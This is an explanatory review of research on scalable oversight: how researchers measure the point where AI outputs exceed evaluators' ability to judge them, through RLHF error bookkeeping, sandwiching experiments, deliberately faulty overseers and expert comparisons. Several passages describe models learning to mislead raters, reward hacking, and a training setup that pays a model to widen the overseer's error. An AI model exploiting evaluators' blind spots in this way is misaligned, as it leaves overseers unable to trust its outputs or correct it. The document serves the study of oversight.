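# Measuring When AI Capability Outruns Human Evaluation of AI Outputs

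## What is measured: correct outputs, approved outputs and evaluators' errors

Developers train and correct AI systems largely by judging their outputs. A person, or sometimes another AI model, decides whether an answer, a computer program or a mathematical proof is good, and developers use that decision to train the system further, repair it, or choose which system to release. This process depends on the evaluator, meaning the person or model judging the output, being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. When a system becomes better at a task than its evaluator, there is a capability gap between them, and developers may no longer be able to learn what they need from the evaluator's judgments. Researchers try to find the point where this happens by giving evaluators outputs already known to be correct or incorrect and counting the evaluators' mistakes.

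Developers can repair only the faults that someone can see. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that much of the company's safety work still relied on people reading and understanding what models produce. People did this to make training data, review transcripts of model behaviour and judge whether a new version was an improvement. Once people no longer understand a model's actions on many tasks, he expects the work to resemble raising a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He plans to build a model about as good at alignment research as people are, whose work human researchers can still follow, and have it work on aligning stronger systems. For that plan to work, someone must notice if researchers stop being able to follow what the model does.

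Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's experimental design, now called sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, and experts check the result.

### RLHF and its three signals

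The best-known way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic version with three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then ask people which of several answers they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

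RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. When a program can check the result, as with a numerical answer in mathematics, developers can train on that check directly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, who tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing, separate three signals that are easy to run together:

- True correctness is what developers want. Establishing it usually takes several experts working without a time limit, which costs too much for training at scale.
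- Human ratings are what developers can collect, typically from individuals in a hurry. People take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long.
- The reward model's score is a cheap imitation of the ratings. It inherits the raters' weaknesses and adds errors of its own.

Training raises the reward model's score, and developers hope that correctness rises too. According to Lambert, when they optimize the score too far, real quality usually improves for a while and then declines, even as the score keeps rising. A system is reward hacking when it scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

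A flawed score can do more harm when people like the wrong outputs it rewards, because developers may not notice the problem. If a language model learns that repeating certain rare words raises its score, a developer who reads a few samples will catch it, since people dislike the result. If the model instead learns to write wrong answers that people like, human ratings also rise, and reading samples may not help. Wen and colleagues point out that developers can fall for the same answers.

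### The approval-correctness gap

Some bookkeeping makes this precise. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are correct, and let an evaluator accept or reject each one. Four rates describe the outcome:

- The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the evaluator accepts.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of *wrong* outputs that the evaluator accepts.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of *correct* outputs that the evaluator rejects.
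- The error rate is the share of all outputs that the evaluator misjudges, in either direction.

Every accepted output is either correct or wrong, so

approval rate = *a* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *a*) × FPR.

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the amount by which approval overstates correctness:

gap = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × FNR.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) call this quantity judge bias. They write mainly about AI models as evaluators but note that the same mathematics applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts. The identity holds regardless of why evaluators err.

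Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and evaluators accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Training then raises the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers accepted, from 40% to 65% and changes nothing else.

| Of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 54 | 54 |
| Right and rejected | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong and accepted | 16 | 26 |
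| Wrong and rejected | 24 | 14 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 80% |
| Correct | 60% | 60% |
| Gap | 10 points | 20 points |
| Error rate | 22% | 32% |

A developer who looks only at approval sees an improvement of ten points, and all ten of the newly approved answers are wrong.

The gap alone is a poor guide to how well people judge, because wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected can cancel out. This happens when *a* equals FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is 80% for the evaluators in the "before" column. If 80 of the 100 answers were right, these evaluators would reject 8 right answers and accept 8 wrong ones, so they would accept 80 in total and the gap would be zero. If more than 80 were right, they would accept fewer answers than were right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this threshold for AI judges. A small gap reported without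 the two error rates therefore shows little about how well the evaluators judged.

Someone who knows both error rates can also run the calculation backwards and recover correctness from approval, with a correction that Lee and colleagues take from work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

*a* = (approval rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

For the evaluators before training, this gives (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 60%, which is correct. But if the developer measures the error rates once, trains the model, and applies the old rates to the new approval figure, the result is (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 80%. The outdated correction doubles the false gain from ten points to twenty. Researchers therefore have to measure the error rates on the trained model's outputs, which requires new reference answers (the answers they treat as true when they score evaluators).

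Zhou (2026) observes in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that the gap can never exceed 1 − *a*, since approval cannot pass 100%. A model that is right 95% of the time can be overstated by at most five points, while hard tasks, where most outputs are wrong, leave room for a much larger gap. As a model improves, though, its remaining errors may be exactly the ones people miss, in which case the false positive rate rises along with *a*. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, a 2026 study of models that answer questions about images, warns that better task performance does not necessarily make the remaining errors easier for people to spot. It includes a set of 2,728 items that uses human judgments to separate obvious errors from elusive ones.

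### Four meanings of "outrun"

The claim that AI capability has outrun human evaluation can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not settle whether the others are true.

In the most drastic case, evaluators do no better than chance, accepting wrong outputs as often as correct ones. Zhou calls the difference between the two acceptance rates, (1 − FNR) − FPR, discrimination. In the worked example it falls from 50 points to 25. At zero, approvals contain no information about correctness, and the correction formula cannot be used because its denominator is also zero. An evaluator can have a low error rate and still have zero discrimination. If 95% of outputs are correct, for example, an evaluator who accepts everything errs only 5% of the time. Researchers therefore need a good number of wrong outputs as well as correct ones to measure discrimination.

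An evaluator can do far better than chance and still be less accurate than the model it judges. If a model answers 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and the evaluator's verdicts on those answers are right 90% of the time, reversing every answer the evaluator rejects would lower accuracy from 95% to 90%. Researchers can detect this only by scoring the evaluator and the model on the same questions.

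The condition also makes comparisons between models less reliable. Suppose an evaluator answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks models against his own answers. A model that gets those 80 right and 10 more scores 90. A better model that gets those 80 right and 15 more scores only 85, because each extra correct answer contradicts the evaluator. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses in such cases. They also show that an evaluator who is right 85% of the time may still overstate or understate a model's score by 15 points. Statistical correction can reduce the number of true labels needed to measure a model's score, but when the evaluator is no more accurate than the model, no unbiased method can reduce it by more than half.

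Evaluators can also be systematically misled, which is worse than ordinary noise. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a program picked the best of many candidates using a score that correlated only 0.5 with true quality. With 4,096 candidates, its choice still captured 50.2% of the gain that a perfect score would have delivered. Real reward models do worse than this under optimization, because a learned evaluator makes errors that a system can find and repeat. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true quality eventually fell as optimization against such a model continued.

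Measuring this requires comparing the evaluator's false positive rate before and after a model has trained on the evaluator's verdicts, or on something that imitates them. Testing how much the evaluator knows is not a substitute. Zhou studied a small AI judge that could solve 93% of a set of school mathematics problems by itself. After another copy of the model had trained against its verdicts, the judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers it was shown. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was given, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers in a smaller sample. The judge already had the knowledge it needed, but did not use it when asked for a verdict in the original way.

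Finally, evaluators may lack the time to check outputs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites an older definition of scalable oversight, from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, that concerns making good use of limited human oversight. It reports no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Mathematicians faced this problem in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), a hostile opinion paper, argues that releases on this scale overwhelm limited human attention. That argument does not depend on the paper's view of the manuscripts' worth. The relevant measurements are hours spent per output and how accuracy changes as those hours increase. An experiment with a single short time limit cannot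 show whether evaluators fail for lack of skill or lack of time.

Evaluators' confidence does not show whether their judgments are correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They tested the code and looked at its results, but they did not gather the particular evidence needed to reveal a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

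### Judging and producing

An evaluator may still be able to judge the outputs of a more capable AI, because judging an output is a different task from producing it. In an earlier post, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike treats it as a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and gives this as one reason for his optimism.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) gives several reasons why judging an answer might be easier than producing one. One is memory, because people can recognize a name on a list that they could not recall unaided. Another is computation, since for many problems checking a proposed solution takes far less work than searching for one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) gives the example of prime factors, which are hard to find but easy to check by multiplication. People can also tell that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able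 to write it or explain why it is brilliant.

Some of these advantages disappear when the producer is trying to pass the check. Multiplying the factors still exposes a false factorization, however cleverly chosen. Evaluators who rely on recognizing a correct answer are easier to fool, because a system trained on people's approval can learn which wrong answers look familiar and right.

Studies comparing how well AI models check answers with how well they produce them give mixed results. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A checker that called every step correct would agree with the human annotators on exactly the steps that were correct, so it would match its score as an author without checking anything. Only the amount by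 which a model's checking score exceeds its score as an author is therefore evidence that it can check. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models' accuracy at judging answers without a reference was close to their accuracy at producing them, and that smaller models were worse at judging.

Even with formal proof, the most favourable case, people still have to do some of the judging. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a proof that a computer could check line by line. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the proofs at 20.6 megabytes and the statements that people still had to read at 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The computer can check that a proof follows from its definitions, but an expert has to decide whether those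 definitions express the question that mathematicians meant to ask. The statements contained 218 definitions written specially for them. Four weeks after publication, experts were still disputing whether one of the ten formal statements meant what OpenAI said it did.

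## Sandwiching: non-experts supervise a model and experts check the result

Sandwiching is named for the model's position between non-experts and experts: it does better than the non-experts on the chosen task but worse than the experts. Researchers need the experts' judgments as a standard for counting the non-experts' mistakes.

### Cotra's proposal and the objections to it

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021, using OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as her example. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of medical text, perhaps enough to give better advice than strangers on a web forum, but by default it continued a prompt much as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who knew less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

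Ajeya Cotra wanted tasks that can't be scored automatically. A program can learn Go from wins and losses, so its developers don't need to understand its moves. Medical advice has no such score, so someone has to judge it.

In her recipe, developers would first train the model on demonstrations and feedback from experts to set the standard. They would then look for a procedure that let non-experts train it to the same standard. For example, people who cannot code would train a coding model, or people fluent in only one language would train a translator. The non-experts could split the work among many people or use AI assistants to explain technical terms, but they could not use anything the experts had contributed.

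One early critic saw an 80% chance that nobody would find a method that worked across fields without major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that few people had worked on the problem, so nobody knew how hard it was. The critic answered that people had struggled with very similar problems for centuries, and gave the example of a business owner hiring a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, yet an owner who also knows contract law usually ends up with a better contract. Another critic doubted that the design could handle moral questions, on which experts disagree without any of them being mistaken. This leaves the non-experts without an agreed standard to match.

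Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, cautiously welcomed the proposal. They would have preferred more work on finding where a model stores its knowledge, and they worried that making a model useful at one task would take a lot of engineering with no wider value. They also said that the experts' check works only while the model is not capable enough to fool the experts too, and only if researchers do not use it too often. A team that keeps revising its method until the experts approve may end up with one that only happens to pass.

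MIRI's researchers and Cotra also disagreed about whether success would extrapolate to stronger models. Cotra thought that a method that worked in several fields, for people at several skill levels, would probably keep working when models became slightly better than the best experts. The MIRI side answered that success might depend on conditions that would no longer hold for a stronger system, such as the model's limited grasp of human psychology. They wanted researchers to list those conditions next to their results. Cotra conceded that her projects did not directly address models that behave well only while people are training them.

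### The protocol

Anthropic turned the proposal into a procedure with an inner and an outer loop:

1. Researchers choose a task and confirm that unaided non-experts do badly on it, that the model has most of the knowledge it needs, and that experts do better than both.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, with no help from the experts. They repeat this until they are convinced that they have succeeded.
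3. Experts judge the resulting model against one trained under their own careful supervision.
4. Researchers revise the supervision method and run the experiment again.

The difference between the two models in step 3 measures how much performance was lost because the non-experts lacked expertise. Step 2 also measures how well the non-experts judge when to stop, since they have to decide this themselves and can be wrong. The long-run aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to carry out step 3 on a model that surpasses every expert.

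### The 2022 experiment

Anthropic ran a simplified version of sandwiching. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and fixed answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on topics from school subjects to professional specialities. The other used QuALITY, which asks multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. They counted as non-experts only because of this time limit, since any educated reader with enough time could have answered the questions.

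The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Anthropic hired ten people, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything and could clear the conversation and start again. After each question they saw the correct answer, which a real supervisor would not see.

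Anthropic excluded one participant from each group's results. Without help, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, well above the model, so they had little to gain from its assistance. The exclusion follows from the design, but it also removes the people whom assistance was most likely to fail.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
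| Four people voting, unaided | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people voting, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a reward model picked the version to use. Votes from confident participants counted more. The expert figure for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from readers with no time limit.

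A person working with the model beat the model's best score by about ten points on both tasks, which closed about 40% of the gap between the model and the experts on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY. The voting rows show that the model had little advantage over non-experts on MMLU, where four unaided people together already matched its best score.

Participants developed sensible habits. On MMLU they learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic. They asked for definitions before asking the question itself, or reset the conversation and asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question to look for inconsistencies. On QuALITY they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story, which took little effort and would expose a made-up quotation.

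Participants were less good at judging when their answers were right. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% without the assistant to 80% with it. When the weighted vote's confidence was 99%, the highest possible, its answer was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Anthropic concluded that the method was not fit for high-stakes use, and reported cases in which participants accepted confident, plausible falsehoods they could not check.

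The experiment showed that people can get more out of a flawed assistant than it gives when asked directly, and that researchers can measure this with existing models. It did not test an assistant that works against its user. Anthropic called the model "misaligned" only in the sense that it performed worse than it could have, and its mistakes were accidental. Participants learned to exploit its tendency to contradict itself after a reset and to back down when they corrected it. A model trained to get wrong answers accepted might stay consistent. Anthropic noted that debate, in which a model may have to argue for a wrong answer, would be a harder test.

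### Judging the model or deferring to it

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that assisted participants were less likely to be right on MMLU when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. They suggest that participants may have achieved part of the MMLU gain simply by answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest.

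A hypothetical example shows how much this rule can achieve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60, getting 15 of those right, for a score of 55. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't, so it scores 60. If she keeps her 40 known answers and copies the model on the rest, she scores 40 + 36, or 76. Although she has evaluated none of the model's answers, the scores of 55, 60 and 76 are close to those Anthropic reported for MMLU.

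The reanalysis is inconclusive because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard, which would produce the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues also accept that the rule does not explain the QuALITY result. But if deference explains much of the advantage on MMLU, that advantage should shrink as models improve, because there will be fewer questions that the person can answer and the model cannot.

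Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that participants would know little about, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, chosen so that GPT-3.5's answer was right on exactly three. After talking with the model, participants improved their accuracy from 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% by copying its answer every time.

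The published counts also give a rough estimate of discrimination, the difference between the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers. When the model's original answer was wrong, participants reached the correct answer in 72 of 192 cases, so they ended up agreeing with the model about 62% of the time. When the model was right, they agreed with it about 82% of the time, which puts discrimination at about 20 percentage points. This slightly overstates their ability to spot wrong answers, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40 of the 72, participants caught the model in contradictions or pieced the answer together from what it told them.

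A second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and better tools, but the results were similar. For each of 48 questions, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. Their accuracy was 74%, or 73% for those who also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Another ten people, who had web search but no AI, scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 of the others. Ten people are too few to support a strong conclusion, but their result suggests that web search brought the non-experts nearly level with the model. Whether someone counts as a non-expert in these experiments depends a good deal on which tools the researchers let them use.

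### Replacing the non-expert with a weaker model

Experiments with people usually take weeks, because researchers have to design and pilot a procedure and then pay participants who may need tens of minutes for each question. Samuel Bowman, who led Anthropic's experiment, therefore suggested "artificial sandwiching", in which a weaker language model takes the place of the non-expert, so that a trial takes hours. For example, a small model might judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that can read only short passages might question one that has read an entire book.

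Experimenters can also handicap judges in ways other than Anthropic's five-minute limit. In one proposed project, people would train a model to answer questions about long documents while each person saw only snippets of about 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Readers of the full document would then check the answers. Such handicaps widen the choice of tasks because the experts only need to work without the handicap and don't need rare knowledge.

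Using a weaker model as the supervisor provides no evidence about people. The model may miss different errors from the ones people miss, and researchers get no practice in recruiting and instructing human supervisors. Bowman also argued that if the two models differ only in ability, the weak one should simply accept the strong one's answer, and the experiment then teaches researchers nothing about oversight. Experimenters therefore have to introduce a conflict deliberately. Debate does so by assigning one side the wrong answer, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) takes this approach with a weaker model as judge. One suggestion for chess was to have a strong program recommend bad moves at a rate set by the experimenter, and to see how much a weak player could still learn from it.

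### Overseers with known faults

A 2025 experiment used short computer programs with deliberate faults as overseers. The task was a simplified version of the party game Codenames, with six good words and four bad ones. A language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, gives a one-word clue. A fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed by then.

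The overseer estimates this score by comparing pairs of words, and the clue-giver trains on the estimate. A faultless overseer makes all the comparisons and gets the score exactly right. The experimenters also built lazy overseers, which do not go through all the good words, negligent ones, which skip some of the bad words, and biased ones, which misjudge similarity itself. They then tried two forms of assistance:

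- The clue-giver names the good words it is aiming at. The overseer no longer has to search for them, so laziness stops mattering.
- A second model points out bad words that the guesser might pick before one of those targets. The overseer only has to check these warnings, so negligence stops mattering too.

Neither helps against bias, because the overseer still makes the final comparison with the same faulty sense of similarity. Which remedy fixes which fault follows from how the programs work, so these matches are not discoveries. But they do make explicit which weakness of the supervisor a method repairs and why the repair should carry over to another task, an argument that sandwiching studies usually leave out.

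The more informative part of the experiment gave the clue-giver a reason to deceive. Its training reward was

*R* = *R*ₒ + α(*R*ₒ − *R*ᵣ),

where *R*ₒ is the reward from the flawed overseer, *R*ᵣ is the reward a faultless one would have given, and α sets the strength of the incentive. The bracket is close kin to the approval-correctness gap, so a positive α pays the model for widening the gap. If a supervision method holds up even then, its success is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

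When the overseer skipped one of the four bad words and there was no assistance, an α of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 words. The overseer's score fell by only about 0.05, so a developer watching that score would hardly have noticed. Once the clue-giver had to name its targets, the experimenters needed a more negligent overseer and an α of 0.75 to lower the true score by even 0.3. When an overseer had a fault that the assistance did not cover, true scores tended to level off during training while the overseer's scores kept rising. With the added incentive, true scores rose at first and then fell.

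Assistance also reduced the overseer's work. An overseer that made no mistakes made about nine comparisons per clue without assistance, 4.5 when the clue-giver named its targets, and 2.3 when the overseer only checked warnings. But the models trained with assistance finished with slightly lower true scores, about 3.1 and 2.95 words compared with 3.3 without assistance, even though they trained for twice as many steps.

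Codenames gives experimenters an exact true score for every output and complete knowledge of the overseer's faults, which no study with people can offer. The drawback is that the experimenters invented those faults, while human supervisors may be negligent and biased at the same time, in ways nobody has described.

### The experts' ceiling and the tasks that still fit

Every version of sandwiching that uses human experts requires them to be better than the model, because their verdict is the standard and any correct answer that contradicts it counts as an error. These versions can therefore measure a capability gap only below the experts' level, and fewer tasks are suitable as models improve.

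Cotra suggested ways to go beyond that level. Researchers could give experts and non-experts the same AI assistance and see whether the two groups train equally good models. If the assistance works well enough, the experts' extra knowledge should stop making a difference. Agreement between the groups would still be weaker evidence than a known answer, since both could be fooled in the same way. For some tasks, the answer becomes known later. A stock-picking model trained on analysts' judgments can be compared with one trained on what prices actually were a year later.

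*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who know too little to identify the right answer but enough to rule out a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a difficult patient but still be sure that the heart is not the cause. Such exclusions can be enough to estimate a model's accuracy without anyone supplying a correct answer. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that answers wrongly will pick the excluded option a third of the time. If it does so on 5% of all questions, it must be wrong on about 15% and right on about 85%. But experts may tend to exclude obviously wrong options, which a good model never picks, instead of choosing at random. The estimate is then too high.

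Studies that keep the original design have had to search for suitable tasks. Recchia and colleagues used specialist questions that domain experts had verified, and chose them so that the model's accuracy was 75%. The models they used were already old by 2025. They knew of no published test in which a supervision method had beaten simply showing people a modern frontier model's answer and its reasons.

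*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that suits much stronger models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). A user wants a website but can describe it only vaguely, and the model has to write the full list of requirements. The reference answer is what the user had in mind. Even a very capable model is not given this at the start, so the task does not go out of date as models improve, the way exam questions do.

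Their method breaks the job into small decisions and asks the user to choose between or rank options. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". Across 37 test cases with GPT-5, the resulting documents met 67% of the hidden requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation and 48% with OpenAI's coding tool Codex and no conversation. The largest relative gain they report is 54%, for Gemini, which scored 36% after ordinary conversation and 55% with their method. Google's own coding tool scored 46% without asking the user anything, and the relative gain over that baseline is about 19%.

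For most of these results, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user, and a third model scored the documents. The simulated user had access to the complete list of requirements when it answered. A real person who vaguely wants a recipe site has no such list and may discover what she wants only when she sees the options. The task also measures a different failure from the one in Anthropic's experiment. Zhou and colleagues test whether people can tell a capable model what they want, but a person who does that perfectly may still be unable to see a security hole in the finished website.

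## How judgments of AI outputs change with the evaluator's expertise

A security specialist might find a hole in an AI-built website that its owner would miss. To measure the effect of expertise, researchers give the same AI outputs to evaluators with different levels of it and compare their verdicts. When there are reference answers, researchers can count each group's mistakes. Long reports and medical advice often have no reference answers, so researchers compare the groups with each other or with an AI judge. These comparisons can show that expertise changes verdicts, but not that it makes them more accurate.

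### What agreement statistics measure

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. It can be high by luck. Two people who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them. Researchers therefore use statistics that allow for chance, or that compare orderings:

- Cohen's kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement between two evaluators and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the two random evaluators above. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses on a rating scale.
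- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of evaluators and with missing ratings.
- Rank correlation measures whether two evaluators put items in the same order. Kendall's tau takes every pair of items, subtracts the number of pairs ordered differently from the number ordered the same way, and divides by the total. It runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order), and a variant called tau-b adjusts for ties. Spearman's rho has the same range but uses the items' positions in each ranking.

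None of these formulas uses the correct answers. Suppose two evaluators each accept 50 of 100 answers. They both accept the same 45, both reject another 45, and split on the remaining 10. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.8, which most researchers would consider good. Now suppose the 45 answers they both accepted are long, well written and wrong, and the 45 they both rejected are short and right. Kappa is still 0.8, even though 190 of their 200 verdicts are wrong.

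### GPQA and the distance between experts and non-experts

Rein and colleagues built GPQA in 2023 to test experts and skilled non-experts on questions that only the experts could answer. Specialists wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. The non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, but *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that they scored 34%, nine points above guessing.

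GPQA's human scores measure how well people answer questions, not how well they judge AI outputs. But a person who cannot pick the right option after half an hour of research has little basis for approving or rejecting a model's choice. The dataset was therefore well suited to experiments like sandwiching, as long as models scored between non-experts and experts. GPT-4 scored 39%, just above the non-experts.

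*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) dates the first models that scored above the experts' range to roughly a year after GPQA's construction. Developers now usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both validating experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page on 1 September 2026, with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. This score can't be compared directly with the experts' 65%, which is for the full set. The subset also exaggerates the difference between experts and non-experts, because Rein and colleagues chose its questions by who had answered them correctly.

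Vals AI has stopped running GPQA on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index of model ability on 4 September. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* says it is obsolete to build tests from short text questions that are easy to grade and that human experts answer better than models. Researchers can still use GPQA's answer key to count non-experts' mistakes, but the experts no longer outscore the models they would be supervising.

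### Near-experts and deep experts

On open-ended work, expertise is a matter of degree. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) studied AI systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. It compared an AI judge's scores for these reports, produced by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the scores of people with different levels of knowledge of the subject.

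They hired five freelancers, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. In the near-expert condition, four of them judged reports on 20 existing computer science questions that they considered within or near their field. In the deep-expert condition, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged reports on 25 of these. Each question had three reports, which gave 60 pairs to compare in the near-expert condition and 75 in the deep-expert condition. An evaluator's scores could favour either report or neither, so guessing would match the AI judge roughly a third of the time.

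| Quality judged | Near-experts: agreement with AI judge (tau-b) | Deep experts: agreement with AI judge (tau-b) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the passages | 43.3% (0.26) | 54.7% (0.23) |
| Coverage of expected points | 58.3% (0.49) | 60.0% (0.21) |
| Relevance of citations to claims | 50.0% (0.32) | 50.7% (0.27) |
| Support for claims from citations | 63.3% (0.59) | 53.3% (0.43) |
| Average of the four | 66.7% (0.42) | 58.7% (0.33) |

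Agreement on relevance rose by 11 points with deeper expertise, but rank correlation fell slightly on every quality, including relevance. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge imitates a general researcher better than a specialist. If so, a developer who validates an AI judge against near-experts will overestimate how well it imitates specialists.

The evidence for this is thin. The relevance figures are 26 of 60 pairs and 41 of 75 pairs, a difference that chance could easily produce. The questions and the set of systems also differed between the two conditions. Elicit, a research tool whose reports people consistently ranked lower than the AI judge did, was included only in the near-expert condition. Removing it should have raised the deep experts' agreement with the AI judge, so the fall in their overall agreement is somewhat stronger evidence than the rise on relevance.

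A follow-up tested whether evaluators would defer to the AI judge when shown the cases where it had contradicted them on relevance, along with its reasons. They could keep their own answer, switch to the AI's, or accept the AI's as a subjective but reasonable alternative. In both conditions, they kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched significantly more often than deep experts, who tended to call the difference subjective. Without a reference answer, it is impossible to tell whether evaluators who switched were correcting a mistake or just deferring to the AI.

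*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the basic design of showing the same outputs to different evaluators. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and a small open model, Mixtral, answered them. The scientists and a language-model developer then described what was wrong with the answers. Of the 49 kinds of comment, 20 came from both sides, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. In one answer about testing an array of microphones, the developer noticed missing detail, while the scientist noticed that the tests were in the wrong order, which nobody could have seen without knowing the history.

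But expertise did not make people check everything. Ten other scientists commented freely on answers about their own papers, and all ten caught misreadings of the content. Only one, who spotted errors in their own name, noticed fabricated citation details. When the researchers then gave them a checklist of possible errors, at least five others found fabricated citation details too. Some of that improvement may come from taking a second look, since the checklist always came last. Any careful reader with access to the papers could have found these errors, but the experts had not been looking for them.

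### Specialist physicians and AI judges

The largest recent comparison comes from medicine. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. They matched 149 practising US physicians to questions in their own specialties. The physicians made 1,156 blind comparisons between answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, rating each pair on accuracy, clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of verification and completeness.

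Physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer on accuracy more often than they preferred the alternative, by 24.7 percentage points. Claude and Gemini were close to even, at −1.5 and −2.1 points, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1. OpenEvidence also ranked first on the other four qualities and on questions from HealthBench, an existing medical benchmark.

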